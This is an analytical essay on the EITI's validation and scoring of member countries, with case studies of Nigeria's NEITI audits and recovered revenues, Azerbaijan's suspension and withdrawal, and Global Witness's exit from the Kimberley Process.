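The three components count equally towards the average score, although the transparency component has 23 requirements and the other two have four each. Each transparency requirement therefore makes up 1/69 of the score, compared with 1/12 for each requirement in the other components.

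This scoring produces odd results. Senegal received 100 points for its work plan, and the last 10 of those added 0.83 points to its overall score. It received only 50 for transfers of mining revenue to local government, and the Board noted that money due to mining communities had still not been paid. Raising that 50 to 90 would have added 0.58 points to the overall score, less than the last 10 points for the work plan did.

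Armenia scored 89.5 points in April 2024, under the previous scoring model, the highest of the 14 results that the EITI lists for that year. Germany scored 89, and the Central African Republic came last with 45 and was suspended. The points measure how well each country carried out the EITI's requirements, not how much money went missing, so Armenia's half-point lead over Germany doesn't mean that its mining revenue is safer.

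A country can also score highly despite large gaps in what the public can see. Argentina received 80 points in 2026, just enough for "very good". But Panorama Minero's *Argentina Scores 80 Points in EITI Standard Implementation Assessment* (2026) reports that the public could not look up who ultimately owned the companies, and that Neuquén and Chubut, two key oil and gas provinces, had not begun to implement the Standard. Tax confidentiality still restricted what the government could disclose about individual companies' payments, the information the EITI originally set out to publish.

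### Complete, true and acted on

Validation checks, to some extent, whether a report is complete, whether it is true, and whether anyone acted on it. A good result on one of these is weak evidence of a good result on the others. The middle column below draws on the EITI's guide for its assessors (EITI, 2025).

| Question | What the assessors look at | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report complete? | Whether the public can see all payments and revenues that the committee considers significant | The committee may have set the threshold too high |
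| Is it true? | Whether the committee followed an approved procedure for assuring the data, including credible independent audits | The auditors may have missed something, or the company may have paid less than it owed |
| Did anyone act on it? | Whether the committee considered the recommendations and followed them up | The underlying problem may remain |

The assessors do not audit the figures again. Senegal scored 90 for data quality, but the Board told it to provide a review of whether the cost audits required by Senegalese law had taken place. These audits matter because a company can lower its tax bill by exaggerating its costs, and reconciliation won't catch that.

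In a 2011 interview about a Peruvian mining company's royalties, Francisco Paris, an EITI regional director, acknowledged that "we do not know if this is what they are supposed to pay". The EITI now asks countries to publish final cost and tax audit reports, which would help show whether companies paid what they owed. But publication is "expected", not "required", and a country loses no points for withholding the reports if its committee has considered the matter and explained the obstacles.

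Senegal scored 90 for acting on recommendations, but the EITI Board encouraged Senegal's committee to consider why some high-priority recommendations were still outstanding. Assessors can give a country credit for a good follow-up process before that process has achieved much.

After a Validation, the Board sometimes requires a change in conduct as well as more disclosure. It told Senegal's government to make sure that the local transfers are paid, but the country's next Validation does not start until October 2030. The EITI also checks countries halfway between Validations, but in those with a high overall score, such as Senegal, it checks only requirements rated "poor" or "very poor". Senegal scored 50 for the transfers, which counts as "limited", so the halfway check will not cover them.

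An auditor could presumably run the same three checks on an AI developer's system card. Confirming that the card contains every promised section would take far less work than the other two.

### From pass or fail to points

In the early years, the EITI Board judged a country either compliant or not. Lujala describes how an independent consultant wrote a Validation report, which the Board used to decide.

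Under the 2016 rules, the secretariat made the first assessment and an outside Validator reviewed it. Countries received grades such as "meaningful progress" or "inadequate progress". The Validator's draft report on the United Kingdom, which had launched the EITI, listed nine requirements that the country had not met, including some on civil society and the award of licences (EITI, 2019). The Board gave the country an overall grade of "meaningful progress" (EITI, *The Board agreed that the United Kingdom has made meaningful progress*).

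The Board adopted a new guide and procedure in December 2020 (EITI 2020) and began giving numerical scores the following year. The United Kingdom's score fell from 90 in EITI's *The United Kingdom has achieved a high overall score* (2021) to 87.5 in EITI's *United Kingdom 2025 Validation Report* (2025). Senegal's score also fell, from 93 in EITI's *Senegal has achieved a very high overall score* to 89. Neither fall shows that the country got worse, because both the Standard and the scoring had changed in between.

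The role of outside experts shrank over these years. At first, an outside consultant wrote the assessment. Later, the consultant only reviewed the secretariat's version. Under the current rules, the Validation Committee can choose whether to bring in an expert.

The latest revision took effect on 1 July 2025. The EITI says the revision drew on the 44 Validations carried out since 2021, and its explainer compares the two models.

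| | 2021 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring grades in the middle of the scale | 30 points | 20 points |
| Bonus | Up to 5 points on one component, worth at most 1.7 overall | Up to 3 points overall |
| Time to next Validation | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 5 years |
| Check between Validations | None | Halfway, for the weakest requirements |
| Partial failure on stakeholder engagement | Suspension | Corrective actions with a deadline, then suspension if there is no progress |

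When the EITI announced the new model, it said that smaller gaps between grades would show progress more clearly and that the bonus would reward countries for using the EITI to tackle problems such as corruption. It also said that governments had complained about the burden of frequent Validations, and that longer intervals between them would leave more time for the work itself.

These reasons are sensible, but most of the changes are also easier on members. Countries lose fewer points for a minor gap than before, the bonus can be nearly twice as large, and a country with a good score can wait five years for its next Validation. Under the old rule on stakeholder engagement, a country that had only partly met one of the requirements faced suspension straight away. The EITI presents the new rule as stronger accountability because the deadline can fall before the next full Validation, but that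 is hard to reconcile with the immediate suspension countries faced before. The best argument for the change is that suspension can hurt the campaigners it is meant to protect, since the national committee may be the only place where officials have to listen to them.

### Mock compliance

Andrew Walter coined the term "mock compliance" for how some East Asian governments responded to international financial standards. They appeared to comply, but their behaviour departed from the standards in ways that were hard to see. Walter expected this to happen where complying is burdensome, refusing openly is damaging, and monitoring is difficult for outsiders.

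Öge (2016), in *Which Transparency Matters?*, argued that the EITI met all of these conditions before 2013. Real openness would have threatened people who profited from bribes and secret deals. Governments that stayed out could lose investment and credit. Few outsiders, least of all poorly funded local groups, could trace the money from contract to spending. The EITI then asked mostly for total revenues, so a government could publish them and gain the benefits of membership without addressing corruption in contracts and public spending. In Öge's data, members disclosed more economic information after joining than their earlier trend suggested, but perceptions of corruption did not change.

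The argument about incentives is convincing, but "mock compliance" seems the wrong name for most of what Öge describes. The governments Walter wrote about broke the rules discreetly. Öge concedes that EITI members "did not directly deceive the global community", because they published what the EITI asked for, which was too little. Stricter checks would catch a government that hides its violations, but if a government obeys rules that are too narrow, the rules themselves have to be widened. The EITI began widening its Standard in 2013, adding disclosures on state-owned companies and later on contracts and owners.

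Öge's *Transparent Autocracies* drew on 35 interviews from 2010 in Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan. It found that both governments gave campaign groups seats on their national EITI committees, as the rules required, but that political and financial pressure made it hard for independent groups to act as watchdogs.

Slow progress might be another sign of box-ticking, since a government that wants only the reputation has every reason to announce its commitment quickly and do the work slowly. But a slow country may instead lack the capacity, as Lujala points out. Lujala found that countries took an average of 5.7 years to get from an official commitment to full compliance, ranging from 2.4 years in Liberia to 9.5 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fenton Villar's average was longer, at about seven years. Fast progress isn't good evidence of sincerity either. Liberia had just come out of a civil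 war, and international agencies were promoting the EITI there as part of wider reforms, so its quick progress may be due as much to them as to its government.

### What the 2022 evaluation found

The *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022), by Voconiq and Square Circle, is the fullest outside assessment of how this works in practice. The two consultancies studied ten countries, surveyed people involved in the EITI, and polled citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. They reported to the EITI's Board and secretariat. Evaluations commissioned by the EITI have tended to be more positive than others, so this one's criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

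Some of the evaluators' interviewees worried that many companies saw the EITI as an obligation and got little use out of it. The evaluators found less evidence of change in how companies behaved than in government, and some companies were starting to disengage. They found few cases in which EITI reporting had explicitly revealed corruption, although many people thought it had helped to make corruption less acceptable. They also found few examples of private lenders or investors taking the EITI into account unless donor money was involved. This fits poorly with the statistical studies that link membership to foreign investment.

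Some people complained that the Standard and Validation were so complex that they used up resources needed for revenue collection and reform. The evaluators described growing unease that the rules left countries too little flexibility, and that in some cases the result was "reporting for reporting's sake". A broader Standard helps with Öge's problem, that governments can comply with a narrow one without addressing corruption, but it can keep a small national office so busy with templates that nobody has time to use the data. The evaluators proposed a modular Standard, which would let each country adopt the parts most relevant to it. The 2025 revision spaced out the Validations but still holds every member to the same Standard.

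The evaluators defend the EITI by arguing that without it, the data and the dialogue between government, companies and civil society "would simply not occur in many countries". They could not observe what would have happened in those countries without the EITI, so the claim rests largely on the judgement of people who take part in it. It is still plausible, particularly where a government had never had to meet its critics before. People in every country the evaluators studied saw the shared committees as one of the scheme's greatest strengths.

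Some of the new data is also relevant to the problem Paris described, because it includes contracts, which readers need to work out what a company owed. By 2024, 41 of the 55 member countries had published at least some of their extractive contracts, up from 35 in 2021, according to EITI's progress report for 2024.

The same progress report gives an example from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the slowest country in Lujala's data. An EITI study of the Sicomines mining venture found that the partners had diverted profits and not built promised infrastructure. The government renegotiated the deal in 2024 and secured an additional $7 billion over ten years. This is the EITI's own account, and it does not cover other pressures that may have contributed. But if even a modest part of the money is due to the study, it would cover the cost of a great deal of EITI reporting.

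Validation can't make a government stay in the EITI long enough to act on what it learns. The evaluators saw no sanction or obvious drawback for a country that gets a mediocre result or leaves. They also understood why the EITI hesitates to expel countries, since expulsion would close the forum that puts pressure on the government. In Burkina Faso, a 2024 study for the national EITI estimated that illicit financial flows in mining totalled $4.93 billion between 2012 and 2021, and recommended closer tracking of fraud. The government has since announced that it is leaving, after which the EITI can't use Validation to check what was done about the recommendations.

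## Nigeria: audits that found missing payments

Voconiq and Square Circle found that EITI reporting has seldom exposed corruption outright. Nigeria is the usual counterexample. Its auditors identified billions of dollars that companies had not paid or that the state oil company had not passed on. The often-cited figure of nearly $10 billion in missing taxes and royalties comes from Nigeria's own audits and covers thirteen years of oil and gas revenue. The government had recovered only about a quarter of it by 2016.

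### A law and an agency

President Olusegun Obasanjo committed Nigeria to the EITI in November 2003. In 2007 Nigeria became the first country to put the scheme into law, according to EITI's *Validation of Nigeria* (2016). The National Assembly of Nigeria's *Nigeria Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (NEITI) Act* (2007) created NEITI, an agency that reports to the president and parliament. It had 54 employees in 2016.

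NEITI must appoint independent auditors every year. They can't have audited an extractive company in the same year, and they can't serve for more than two years in a row. After parliament receives their report, the country's Auditor-General has three months to publish any comment or action by the government.

NEITI's legal duties go much further than its powers. It is supposed to make sure that companies pay everything they owe, but the Act doesn't let it fine anyone. A company that gives false figures or withholds information faces a fine of at least 30 million naira, but only if a court convicts it. Under the Act, only the president can suspend a company's licence, on the recommendation of NEITI's board, which the president appoints. Onwuemenyi (2011) reported in *NEITI uncovers $240bn oil & gas revenue in 10 years* that NEITI was still seeking clarification on whether it could prosecute.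 The Act also requires NEITI to "eliminate all forms of corrupt practices" in oil and mining revenue, which a critic in Pambazuka's *Periscoping Nigeria's NEITI Act 2007* thought was too much to ask of a lean agency.

Having a permanent agency also weakened the national committee, which in Nigeria is NEITI's board. The EITI's assessors found in 2016 that the board had become more of an advisory body, while NEITI's staff did most of the work. The assessors thought this had helped NEITI to innovate, though it had apparently reduced meaningful oversight by the people represented on the board.

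### Checking what companies should have paid

NEITI's auditors do the usual reconciliation of company and government figures, called the financial audit. The Act also requires a physical audit, which tracks the oil itself, and a process audit, which examines how officials and companies do their work. NEITI's reports have covered how much crude buyers loaded, how the government awarded licences, and how much tax each company should have paid.

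Suppose a company owes a 20% royalty on 10 million barrels of oil and values them at $90 each when the proper price is $100. Its records will match the government's, but an auditor who recalculates the royalty will find $20 million missing.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real problem. In its audit for 2009 to 2011, NEITI found that the state oil company, NNPC, and its private partners had no agreed method of pricing oil for royalties and profit tax, SweetCrudeReports reported. EITI's *From resources to revenues* (2026) presents whether companies paid what they should have as the question its members now face, but Nigeria's auditors were already checking this before 2013.

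The reports, however, are long and late. NEITI published its 2013 oil audit in May 2016, and NNPC complained that the press blamed its new managers for what their predecessors had done. People from government, companies and civil society all told the EITI's assessors that the reports were too large to grasp. One donor said errors survived because nobody could read the reports. But an investment bank analyst told the assessors that every bank analyst he knew used EITI information.

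### Where the $10 billion comes from

The exact figure is $9.8 billion, which Ledum Mitee, then NEITI's chairman, gave to reporters after a meeting with President Goodluck Jonathan, apparently in 2013. The Eagle Online quotes Mitee as saying that four cycles of audits had revealed this "potential revenue loss", and that the government had recovered $2 billion. The audits covered 1999–2004, 2005, 2006–2008 and 2009–2011.

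In June 2015, however, a writer on the EITI blog attributed the whole $9.8 billion to the 2009–2011 audit and said that $2.4 billion of it had been recovered. This can't be right if the EITI's later breakdown is correct, and Mitee's version fits that breakdown much better. It lists only $416 million recovered from the 2009–2011 audit, with the rest coming from the three earlier audits ($1 billion, $550 million and $440 million).

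In 2012, before the fourth audit was complete, NEITI put the losses found by the first three at $2.6 billion, according to Channels TV's *NEITI says Ribadu's report followed trend of previous audits* (2012). Subtracting that from the $9.8 billion total leaves roughly $7.2 billion for the fourth.

| Years audited | Missing revenue identified | Recovered by 2016 | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
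| 1999–2008 (three audits) | $2.6 billion | $1.99 billion | 77% |
| 2009–2011 (one audit) | about $7.2 billion | $0.42 billion | 6% |
| **Total** | **$9.8 billion** | **$2.41 billion** | **25%** |

The split is an inference, and it assumes that NEITI counted losses the same way both times. The government also had much less time to pursue the fourth audit's findings. Lay's *Making transparency work for development in Nigeria* reported a recovery of only $443 million from the first three audits, which would be 17%. The EITI lists almost exactly that amount for the 2006–2008 audit alone, so the announcement behind Lay's figure may have covered only that audit.

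Who owed the money is less clear. The EITI blog refers to the debtors only as "the oil companies". The causes Mitee listed were taxes that officials had set too low or companies had underpaid, manipulated processes, and poor interpretation of agreements between the government and companies. "Missing tax and royalty payments" therefore fairly describes much of the total, though probably not all of it. The total seems to leave out most of what NNPC itself owed. By 2015 NEITI was claiming $11.6 billion from NNPC in unpaid gas dividends alone, which is more than the whole total.

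Later totals were larger. In October 2018, NEITI said that $22.06 billion and 481.75 billion naira identified in its audits for 2010 to 2015 had still not reached the treasury, The News Nigeria (2018) reported. NEITI named NNPC, an NNPC subsidiary and private companies as the debtors. A few months later, PRNigeria (2019) put the recoverable revenue identified through NEITI at about $20 billion and quoted its head, Waziri Adio, saying that governments had recovered almost $3 billion. The two totals don't match, but even using the lower one, the share recovered had fallen to about 15%.

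### A levy that companies paid

One recent audit finding led to a payment. Oil companies in Nigeria owe a 3% levy to the Niger Delta Development Commission (NDDC), a public body that funds development in the main oil region. NEITI's audits for 2021 to 2023 identified unpaid levies, and the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC), Nigeria's anti-corruption agency, took up the matter.

The EFCC called in 43 companies and found that 24 of them owed a total of 76.88 billion naira and $81.08 million, according to *EFCC recovers N115bn, $81m NDDC debts from oil companies* (Tsan, 2026). The other 19 owed nothing. An auditor's query does not establish a debt, and this also applies to the $9.8 billion.

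By August 2026 the EFCC had passed 73.37 billion naira and $67.07 million to the NDDC and still held 3.51 billion naira and $14.01 million. Together these sums equal the amount the EFCC said the companies owed. Some companies had paid another 6.71 billion naira and $16.99 million directly to the NDDC. The itemised figures do not add up to the 115 billion naira in the headline, but they are consistent with each other and suggest that the EFCC collected everything it had identified.

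The companies presumably paid because the EFCC can investigate and prosecute them. The fines in the NEITI Act would have been a weak threat, because the 24 companies owed an average of 3.2 billion naira each, more than a hundred times the minimum fine, in addition to their dollar debts. NEITI's legal director, Peter Ogbobine, has called the penalties inadequate and asked for power to double them, according to Realnews' *NEITI Demands Stiffer Sanctions Against Erring Oil Firms*.

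In July 2026 an environmental activist petitioned the Senate about companies that were refusing to meet their obligations to the region. A committee then began investigating an alleged $71.65 million and 30.7 billion naira in unpaid contributions to the Niger Delta Development Commission (Ogundapo, 2026, *Senate panel probes alleged $71.65m, N30.7bn unpaid oil firms' contributions to NDDC*).

### Dividends that never arrived

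NNPC receives dividends from Nigeria LNG, a gas exporter, on the state's behalf and is supposed to pass them to the Federation Account, which the federal, state and local governments share. NEITI's 2013 audit found that NNPC had kept $12.9 billion of these dividends from 2005 to 2013, according to The News Nigeria's *NNPC seizes $12.9billion NLNG dividends* (2016).

At first, a task team of senior officials from across the government, which Obasanjo had set up in 2005, was responsible for recovering such money. An EITI delegation watched it meet in June 2015, with about a hundred people present and hundreds of pages of recommendations to discuss. NEITI's chairman demanded answers from NNPC and the ministries. If an answer was unsatisfactory, the chairman could have that recorded in the minutes and keep the item on the agenda. The team met only seven times between 2012 and 2015, and NEITI's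 acting head complained that agencies were sending junior officials.

In June 2016 Adio took the 2013 audit to the EFCC, which set up a joint task force with NEITI. The Senate formed its own committee. Yet NEITI made the same kind of finding in its audit for 2021. Nigeria LNG had paid NNPC $722.6 million in dividends and interest, which NNPC had neither passed on nor properly accounted for.

The Senate's Public Accounts Committee took this up in August 2026, five years after the dividends were due. Raymond Omachi, the most senior civil servant at the finance ministry, told the senators that the state-owned NNPC and the petroleum regulator had not supplied the records the ministry needed, according to ThisDay's *NEITI Audit Pitches Finance Ministry Against NNPCL Over $3bn Loan* (2026). He asked them to use their powers to make the agencies attend. The ministry had hired an outside firm, Arthur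 Andersen, to investigate the transactions, but the deadline for that work had slipped twice. The committee's chairman told Omachi to arrange a joint meeting.

According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), the central bank, the petroleum regulator, the NDDC and even NEITI missed the Senate committee's opening hearing, and four oil companies stayed away the following week. One company reportedly wrote that the petroleum regulator was its only regulator. The committee gave the four companies 48 hours to appear. The columnist Oke Epia wrote in ThisDay's *Extractives* (2026) that such ultimatums are common in Nigeria and that the press seldom reports what happens after they expire.

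### Legal backing and its limits

The EITI's secretariat has long treated Nigeria as proof that audits with legal backing recover money. In a 2015 blog post, it conceded that NEITI may once have been no more than "a glorified audit", but called the recoveries "impressive impact". The recoveries were small compared with Nigeria's total oil and gas revenue of about $240 billion from 1999 to 2008, but very large for an agency with around 50 staff.

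It is less clear that the law was responsible. The task team that pursued the money was set up two years before the Act, and the EFCC's power to investigate companies doesn't come from the Act. Mitee said the first $2 billion came from "additional assessments", meaning revised tax bills, and the tax authority might have issued some of those without NEITI. The recovery figures come from NEITI and the EITI, which both benefit from reporting large recoveries. When Mitee announced the $2 billion, he was also appealing for a bigger budget.

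Many Nigerians draw the opposite lesson, that the same findings recur because NEITI can't enforce them. Most of the people the EITI's assessors consulted in 2016 wanted the government to prosecute companies under the Act. The assessors urged them to stop equating follow-up with prosecution and to think about how the sector was run. The assessors rated Nigeria's progress on follow-up "satisfactory", but acknowledged that the government did not consistently implement the recommendations.

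Prosecution might well work on private companies, since the threat of it seems to have worked for the levy. But the dividends suggest that stronger powers for NEITI would not be enough. The Senate has a constitutional power to summon witnesses, and witnesses still failed to appear. NNPC is a state company at the centre of the country's finances, and making it pay is a political decision that no auditor can take. This explanation compares only two debts, and the levy was also simpler to calculate, but it accounts for the record better than the wording of the Act does.

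In a reply to the EITI's outside validators, NEITI accused them of being more interested in "ticking boxes and nitpicking" than in measuring real impact. NEITI had a point, since the EITI had warned on its own blog in 2015 that Nigeria could lose its compliant status over flaws in its reporting on solid minerals, a sector that brought in less than 1% of government income.

The latest Validation shows how large the gap between disclosure and collection can be. EITI assessors visited Nigeria from 10 to 14 August 2026 and praised its real-time release of data, according to a NEITI statement on allAfrica. On 13 August, during the visit, Omachi told the Senate that the finance ministry couldn't get NNPC's records.

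Nigeria is well known because its audits found so much, which makes it a poor guide to what the EITI usually achieves. But it shows that an audit can lead to a payment when an agency with the power to compel companies takes up the finding. Few EITI members have an agency like NEITI, and in 2016 only three had a dedicated law.

The government now says it is directing petroleum revenues into the Federation Account. ThisDay's *FG Recommits to EITI, Vows Tighter Oil Revenues Oversight* (2026) reports that a petroleum minister, Ekperikpe Ekpo, said this at the EITI's global conference in October 2026 and cited a new executive order that covers some of the deductions made before the money reaches the account. If the new rules cover the gas dividends and NNPC obeys them, auditors should find fewer missing payments. Ekpo promised a public progress report by the end of 2027.

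## Azerbaijan and the Kimberley Process: civil society under pressure

In Nigeria, an anti-corruption agency was needed to turn an audit finding into a payment. The EITI's design relies more on members of civil society to read the reports and press the government about them, which can work only if they are free to do so.

"Participation" by civil society can mean three things. Campaigners may have a seat on the body that oversees the disclosures. They may have independence, which requires money the government doesn't control and the freedom to criticise it. And they may have the power to make a government that silences them lose something it values. A scheme can provide any one of these without the others. Azerbaijan's government left the EITI after the EITI punished it for restricting campaigners. In the Kimberley Process, the certification scheme against conflict diamonds, one of the groups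 that had helped to create the scheme left after governments overrode the campaigners.

### A protocol to protect the seat

The EITI's civil society protocol sets out what campaigners must be able to do with their seats on the national committees and the international Board. A revised version took effect on 1 January 2015, according to Board minutes that EITI (2015) published. When the Board applied it to Azerbaijan that year, it required the government to let campaigners:

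- express opinions about the EITI without restraint, coercion or reprisal
- operate freely, with access to their bank accounts and to grants
- communicate and cooperate with each other
- take a full part in designing, running and evaluating the EITI
- speak publicly about how the country manages its natural resources.

The protocol protects people "substantively involved in the EITI process", so a government could respect it while harassing journalists or lawyers who had nothing to do with oil. In March 2017 the secretariat told the Board that, as it understood the situation, campaigners in Ethiopia could operate freely within the EITI, although the country was under a state of emergency and civil society faced wider difficulties.

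Within those limits, the protocol had force. The Board could suspend a country over civil society alone, however good its data.

### How Azerbaijan lost its place at the front

Azerbaijan committed itself to the EITI in 2003, published the world's first EITI report in 2005 and became the first compliant country on 16 February 2009. It did not set up its multi-stakeholder group, the committee that is now central to the scheme, until February 2010, according to EITI's *Draft report on initial data collection and stakeholder consultations*.

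Azerbaijan's government tightened its rules for non-governmental organisations from the end of 2013. EITI's *Azerbaijan* (2017), a Board paper by the secretariat, describes three obstacles that a campaign group faced by 2016 if it wanted to spend a foreign grant.

1. The group needed a recent extract from the state register, which it had to renew at least every two years. Without one, it couldn't open a bank account or sign a grant agreement.
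2. It had to register each grant with the Ministry of Justice, which could refuse without giving a reason.
3. The foreign donor had to register the grant as well, and obtain an official opinion that it served a useful purpose.

Ministry officials told the EITI that an extract took five days and that they very rarely refused one. They defended the grant rules by saying that grants were exempt from tax and had sometimes financed terrorism. But one campaigner had applied for an extract seven times in 2014 without success. The ministry refused another campaigner's grant that year because the agreement required the return of any money not used for its intended purpose, then registered the same agreement unchanged in February 2016. A third said that the state council for NGOs had offered about $5,000 for a project, and that the ministry would register this money but refuse a grant from another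 funder for a similar project.

Both accounts may be accurate. The ministry handled 582 requests for extracts in 2015, so it could have approved nearly all of them and still blocked the few groups that scrutinised oil revenue. The secretariat knew of at least five members of the campaigners' EITI coalition who couldn't get an extract.

### Downgrading, suspension and exit

The EITI sent a mission to Baku in September 2014. The next month, its Board judged the situation for civil society "unacceptable" and ordered an early Validation from 1 January 2015, according to Natural Resource Governance Institute's *EITI Reacts to Civil Society Situation in Azerbaijan* (2014). The Board set three remedial actions, but the government didn't carry them out, and in December President Ilham Aliyev signed another restrictive law, according to Publish What You Pay's *Azerbaijan Demoted*.

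Two Azerbaijanis addressed the Board in Brazzaville on 14 April 2015. Shahmar Movsumov, who ran the State Oil Fund, said that NGOs had begun to receive grants again and that events the authorities had blocked were now taking place. Gubad Ibadoglu, a campaigner, said that he was under investigation, that some of his colleagues were in exile, and that a workshop to prepare for the Validation had had to move from Baku to Istanbul. The Board downgraded Azerbaijan that day from "compliant" to "candidate", the first time it had done this to any country, and gave it a year to improve.

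A second Validation began in July 2016. On 21 October, days before the Board was to discuss the result, Aliyev signed a decree to simplify the approval of foreign grants. The Board let Azerbaijan remain a candidate but made its demands much more specific. Under EITI's *Board decision on the Validation of Azerbaijan* (2016), dated 26 October, the government had to abolish all three requirements listed above before the next meeting or face suspension.

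In January 2017 the government made the requirements easier to meet but did not abolish any of the three. Groups got 30 days to register a grant instead of 15, and had to submit fewer documents. They could also register some grants as "service contracts", which did not need the official opinion but made the money taxable.

The Board met again in Bogotá on 8 and 9 March. According to the minutes (EITI 2017), its chair, Fredrik Reinfeldt, reported that Aliyev had told him the law would not change, although the government wanted to stay in the EITI. Most company representatives wanted to avoid suspension, warning that Azerbaijan would probably leave and that local campaigners would then lose the EITI's support. Members from civil society and from other implementing countries replied that Azerbaijan had already had many chances. The Board suspended the country on 9 March, with the oil and gas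 companies opposed and two members abstaining.

Azerbaijan withdrew the next day. The government called the suspension unfair in the State Oil Fund of Azerbaijan's *Statement on future of EITI in Azerbaijan* (2017) and complained that the EITI's mandate had shifted "far from transparency and accountability in extractive sectors".

### What the sanction achieved

Although the companies' prediction had come true within a day, the sanction was not necessarily a mistake. While the government still wanted to keep its membership, the threat of losing it brought some relief. Ogtay Gulaliyev, a coalition member, said in October 2016 that the authorities had lifted a travel ban and unfrozen the bank accounts of some members, according to Turan's *Experts on the decision of EITI*. Several of the government's concessions came shortly before a Board meeting, which suggests that the pressure worked. But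 they were easy to reverse, and the ministry kept the power to decide which groups could receive money.

The EITI had planned a third Validation of Azerbaijan for July 2017, to examine whether campaigners could speak without reprisal and whether those on the national committee were independent of the government. Azerbaijan left before the Validation took place, and the EITI then had nothing more to threaten it with.

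Campaigners disagreed about whether suspension would help. Reinfeldt described them as deeply split, with one group seeing the EITI as the only space it had and another leaning towards suspension. In an account published by Caspian Barrel, the company that holds the state's interests in the Southern Gas Corridor pipelines said that 94 of the 140 members of the NGO Coalition for Increasing Transparency in Extractive Industries had asked the Board not to suspend Azerbaijan. Yet the coalition said in an appeal that its survey before the Bogotá meeting had found that more than 30 members still lacked government registration and that registration problems had blocked 12 grant agreements since 2014.

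The 94 signatures are hard to interpret. Some signatories may have feared losing their only forum, and others may have been speaking for the government. The UN Special Rapporteur on the situation of human rights defenders wrote in a mission statement that the obstacles facing independent members had led to more pro-government groups in the coalition, which allowed the government to control its work. By April 2015 the coalition had elected as its coordinator a member of the state council that awards grants to NGOs, and 26 of its member organisations had received grants from the council. The Board's minutes show that some people doubted the coalition's independence as a result. If the government could influence who was counted, the number of signatures is weak evidence of campaigners' views.

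The EITI had a strong case for acting to protect its credibility. Brendan O'Donnell of Global Witness, an alternate member of the Board, argued in 2015 that the scheme had no credibility while a member state gagged or controlled the citizen groups involved. Global Witness' *Azerbaijan reprimanded by international transparency initiative for civil society crackdowns* described the EITI as the first international body to reprimand the country. If the Board had backed down in 2017, after setting a deadline for three legal changes, other governments would have had little reason to take its deadlines seriously.

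Leaving the EITI seems to have done Azerbaijan little financial harm, at least at first. International lenders had promised to make their support depend on the EITI's human rights guarantees, according to Eurasianet's *Azerbaijan, Dropping Out of Transparency Initiative, Issues Challenge to Foreign Investors*. But the president of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, Suma Chakrabarti, criticised the EITI's decision and said that the bank's pipeline loan was progressing, according to APA's *EBRD pushes on with Azerbaijan gas loan*. Five days after the exit, the pipeline company sold another $1 billion of bonds at a yield of 5.80%, compared with 7.00% when it first issued them. The exit didn't scare investors away, but the lower yield doesn't show that they approved of it, because the state guaranteed the bonds and market conditions had changed.

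### Disclosure without the EITI

Azerbaijan kept publishing its oil revenues. A decree of 5 April 2017 created a national transparency commission, which continued to hire outside firms for the yearly reconciliation. Baker Tilly did the 2017 reconciliation, which appears in the Extractive Industries Transparency Commission of Azerbaijan's *Extractive Industries Transparency Independent Auditor's Report*. In Azernews' *Azerbaijan drafts first report on transparency in extractive sector beyond EITI*, officials said they had added new information, including the state oil company's social spending. Azernews later reported that the commission had chosen Grant Thornton in July 2019 to prepare the report for 2018–2019.

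Baker Tilly gave no assurance about the figures and said its procedures were not designed to identify fraud. This is normal for this type of work, so it isn't a sign that standards fell after the exit. Its contract was with the State Oil Fund, which receives oil revenue and runs the commission's secretariat. Baker Tilly couldn't share supporting documents without permission.

The commission still invited civil society to take part, and 44 representatives registered and helped prepare the report. But no outside body can now examine whether they are independent, or penalise the government if they are not.

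Some scrutiny comes from within the state. In 2025 the Chamber of Accounts pointed to gaps between the Oil Fund's forecast and actual revenue and called for more transparency with contractors (Hasanov, 2025, *Azerbaijan's top auditor calls for upgrading SOFAZ management practices*). That work is useful, but a state auditor can't replace campaigners who are free to embarrass the state, and in Azerbaijan the freedom to argue about the figures has proved much harder to preserve than the figures themselves.

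### Why Global Witness left the Kimberley Process

The Kimberley Process requires its members to pass national laws and control imports and exports of rough diamonds, so that buyers can avoid stones that finance wars. Like the EITI, it brings together governments, industry and civil society. Global Witness exposed the trade in conflict diamonds, helped set up the scheme and became an official observer in 2003.

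The civil society coalition broke with the Kimberley Process over Marange, a diamond field in Zimbabwe. The army seized it in 2008 and killed around 200 miners, according to Global Witness. In June 2011 the scheme's chair, Mathieu Yamba, approved exports from Zimbabwe without the required consent of all member states. The coalition walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa in protest, and in October it announced a boycott of the next one. Yamba replied that the meeting would go ahead and he would "continue to work with those who wish so", according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Politics, Principles and Practice* (2011).

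The meeting authorised exports from two companies at Marange. Campaign groups said that the scheme had given up its main leverage over Zimbabwe, because the government had not yet carried out reforms it had promised. Global Witness announced on 5 December that it was leaving. It argued that the Kimberley Process had failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire, to take serious action over years of blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela, and to stop diamonds from fuelling violence and corruption in Zimbabwe. The group said the scheme had become "an accomplice to diamond laundering" because dirty stones were being mixed with clean ones.

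The diamond industry asked the departing group to reconsider. Eli Izhakoff, president of the World Diamond Council, conceded that the system was imperfect but told the trade magazine JCK that "you cannot contribute to the process if you are no longer engaged". A campaigner at another group said that the scheme was necessary and that their group would push for reform for another year. They expected other human rights groups to consider leaving too if nothing changed.

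Izhakoff's point is fair in general but less persuasive here, because campaigners had been engaged for more than eight years and the chair had just shown that he could proceed without them. If Global Witness had stayed, it would have kept its access to meetings, but it would also have lent credibility to certificates it no longer believed in.

The two schemes failed campaigners in different ways, and Azerbaijan's own commission in a third.

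| | Seat | Independence | Power to trigger a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EITI in Azerbaijan, 2014–2017 | On the national committee and the international Board | Weak, since the state controlled registration and grants | Yes, through the Board, until the government left |
| Azerbaijan's commission, from 2017 | Registered representatives take part in the yearly report | Doubtful, since the government had refused to change the law | No outside body can impose one |
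| Kimberley Process, 2011 | Observers at meetings | Strong for groups such as Global Witness | None, since governments could proceed without them |

### The case for slow consensus

People who run these schemes tend to think critics give up on them too early. Moberg and Rich's *Beyond governments* makes much the same case for small, agreed steps as their 2015 book. The EITI started with publishing revenues. That might not be a country's most pressing problem, but it brought people together, and in many countries they went on to discuss whether the deals were good and how the government spent the money.

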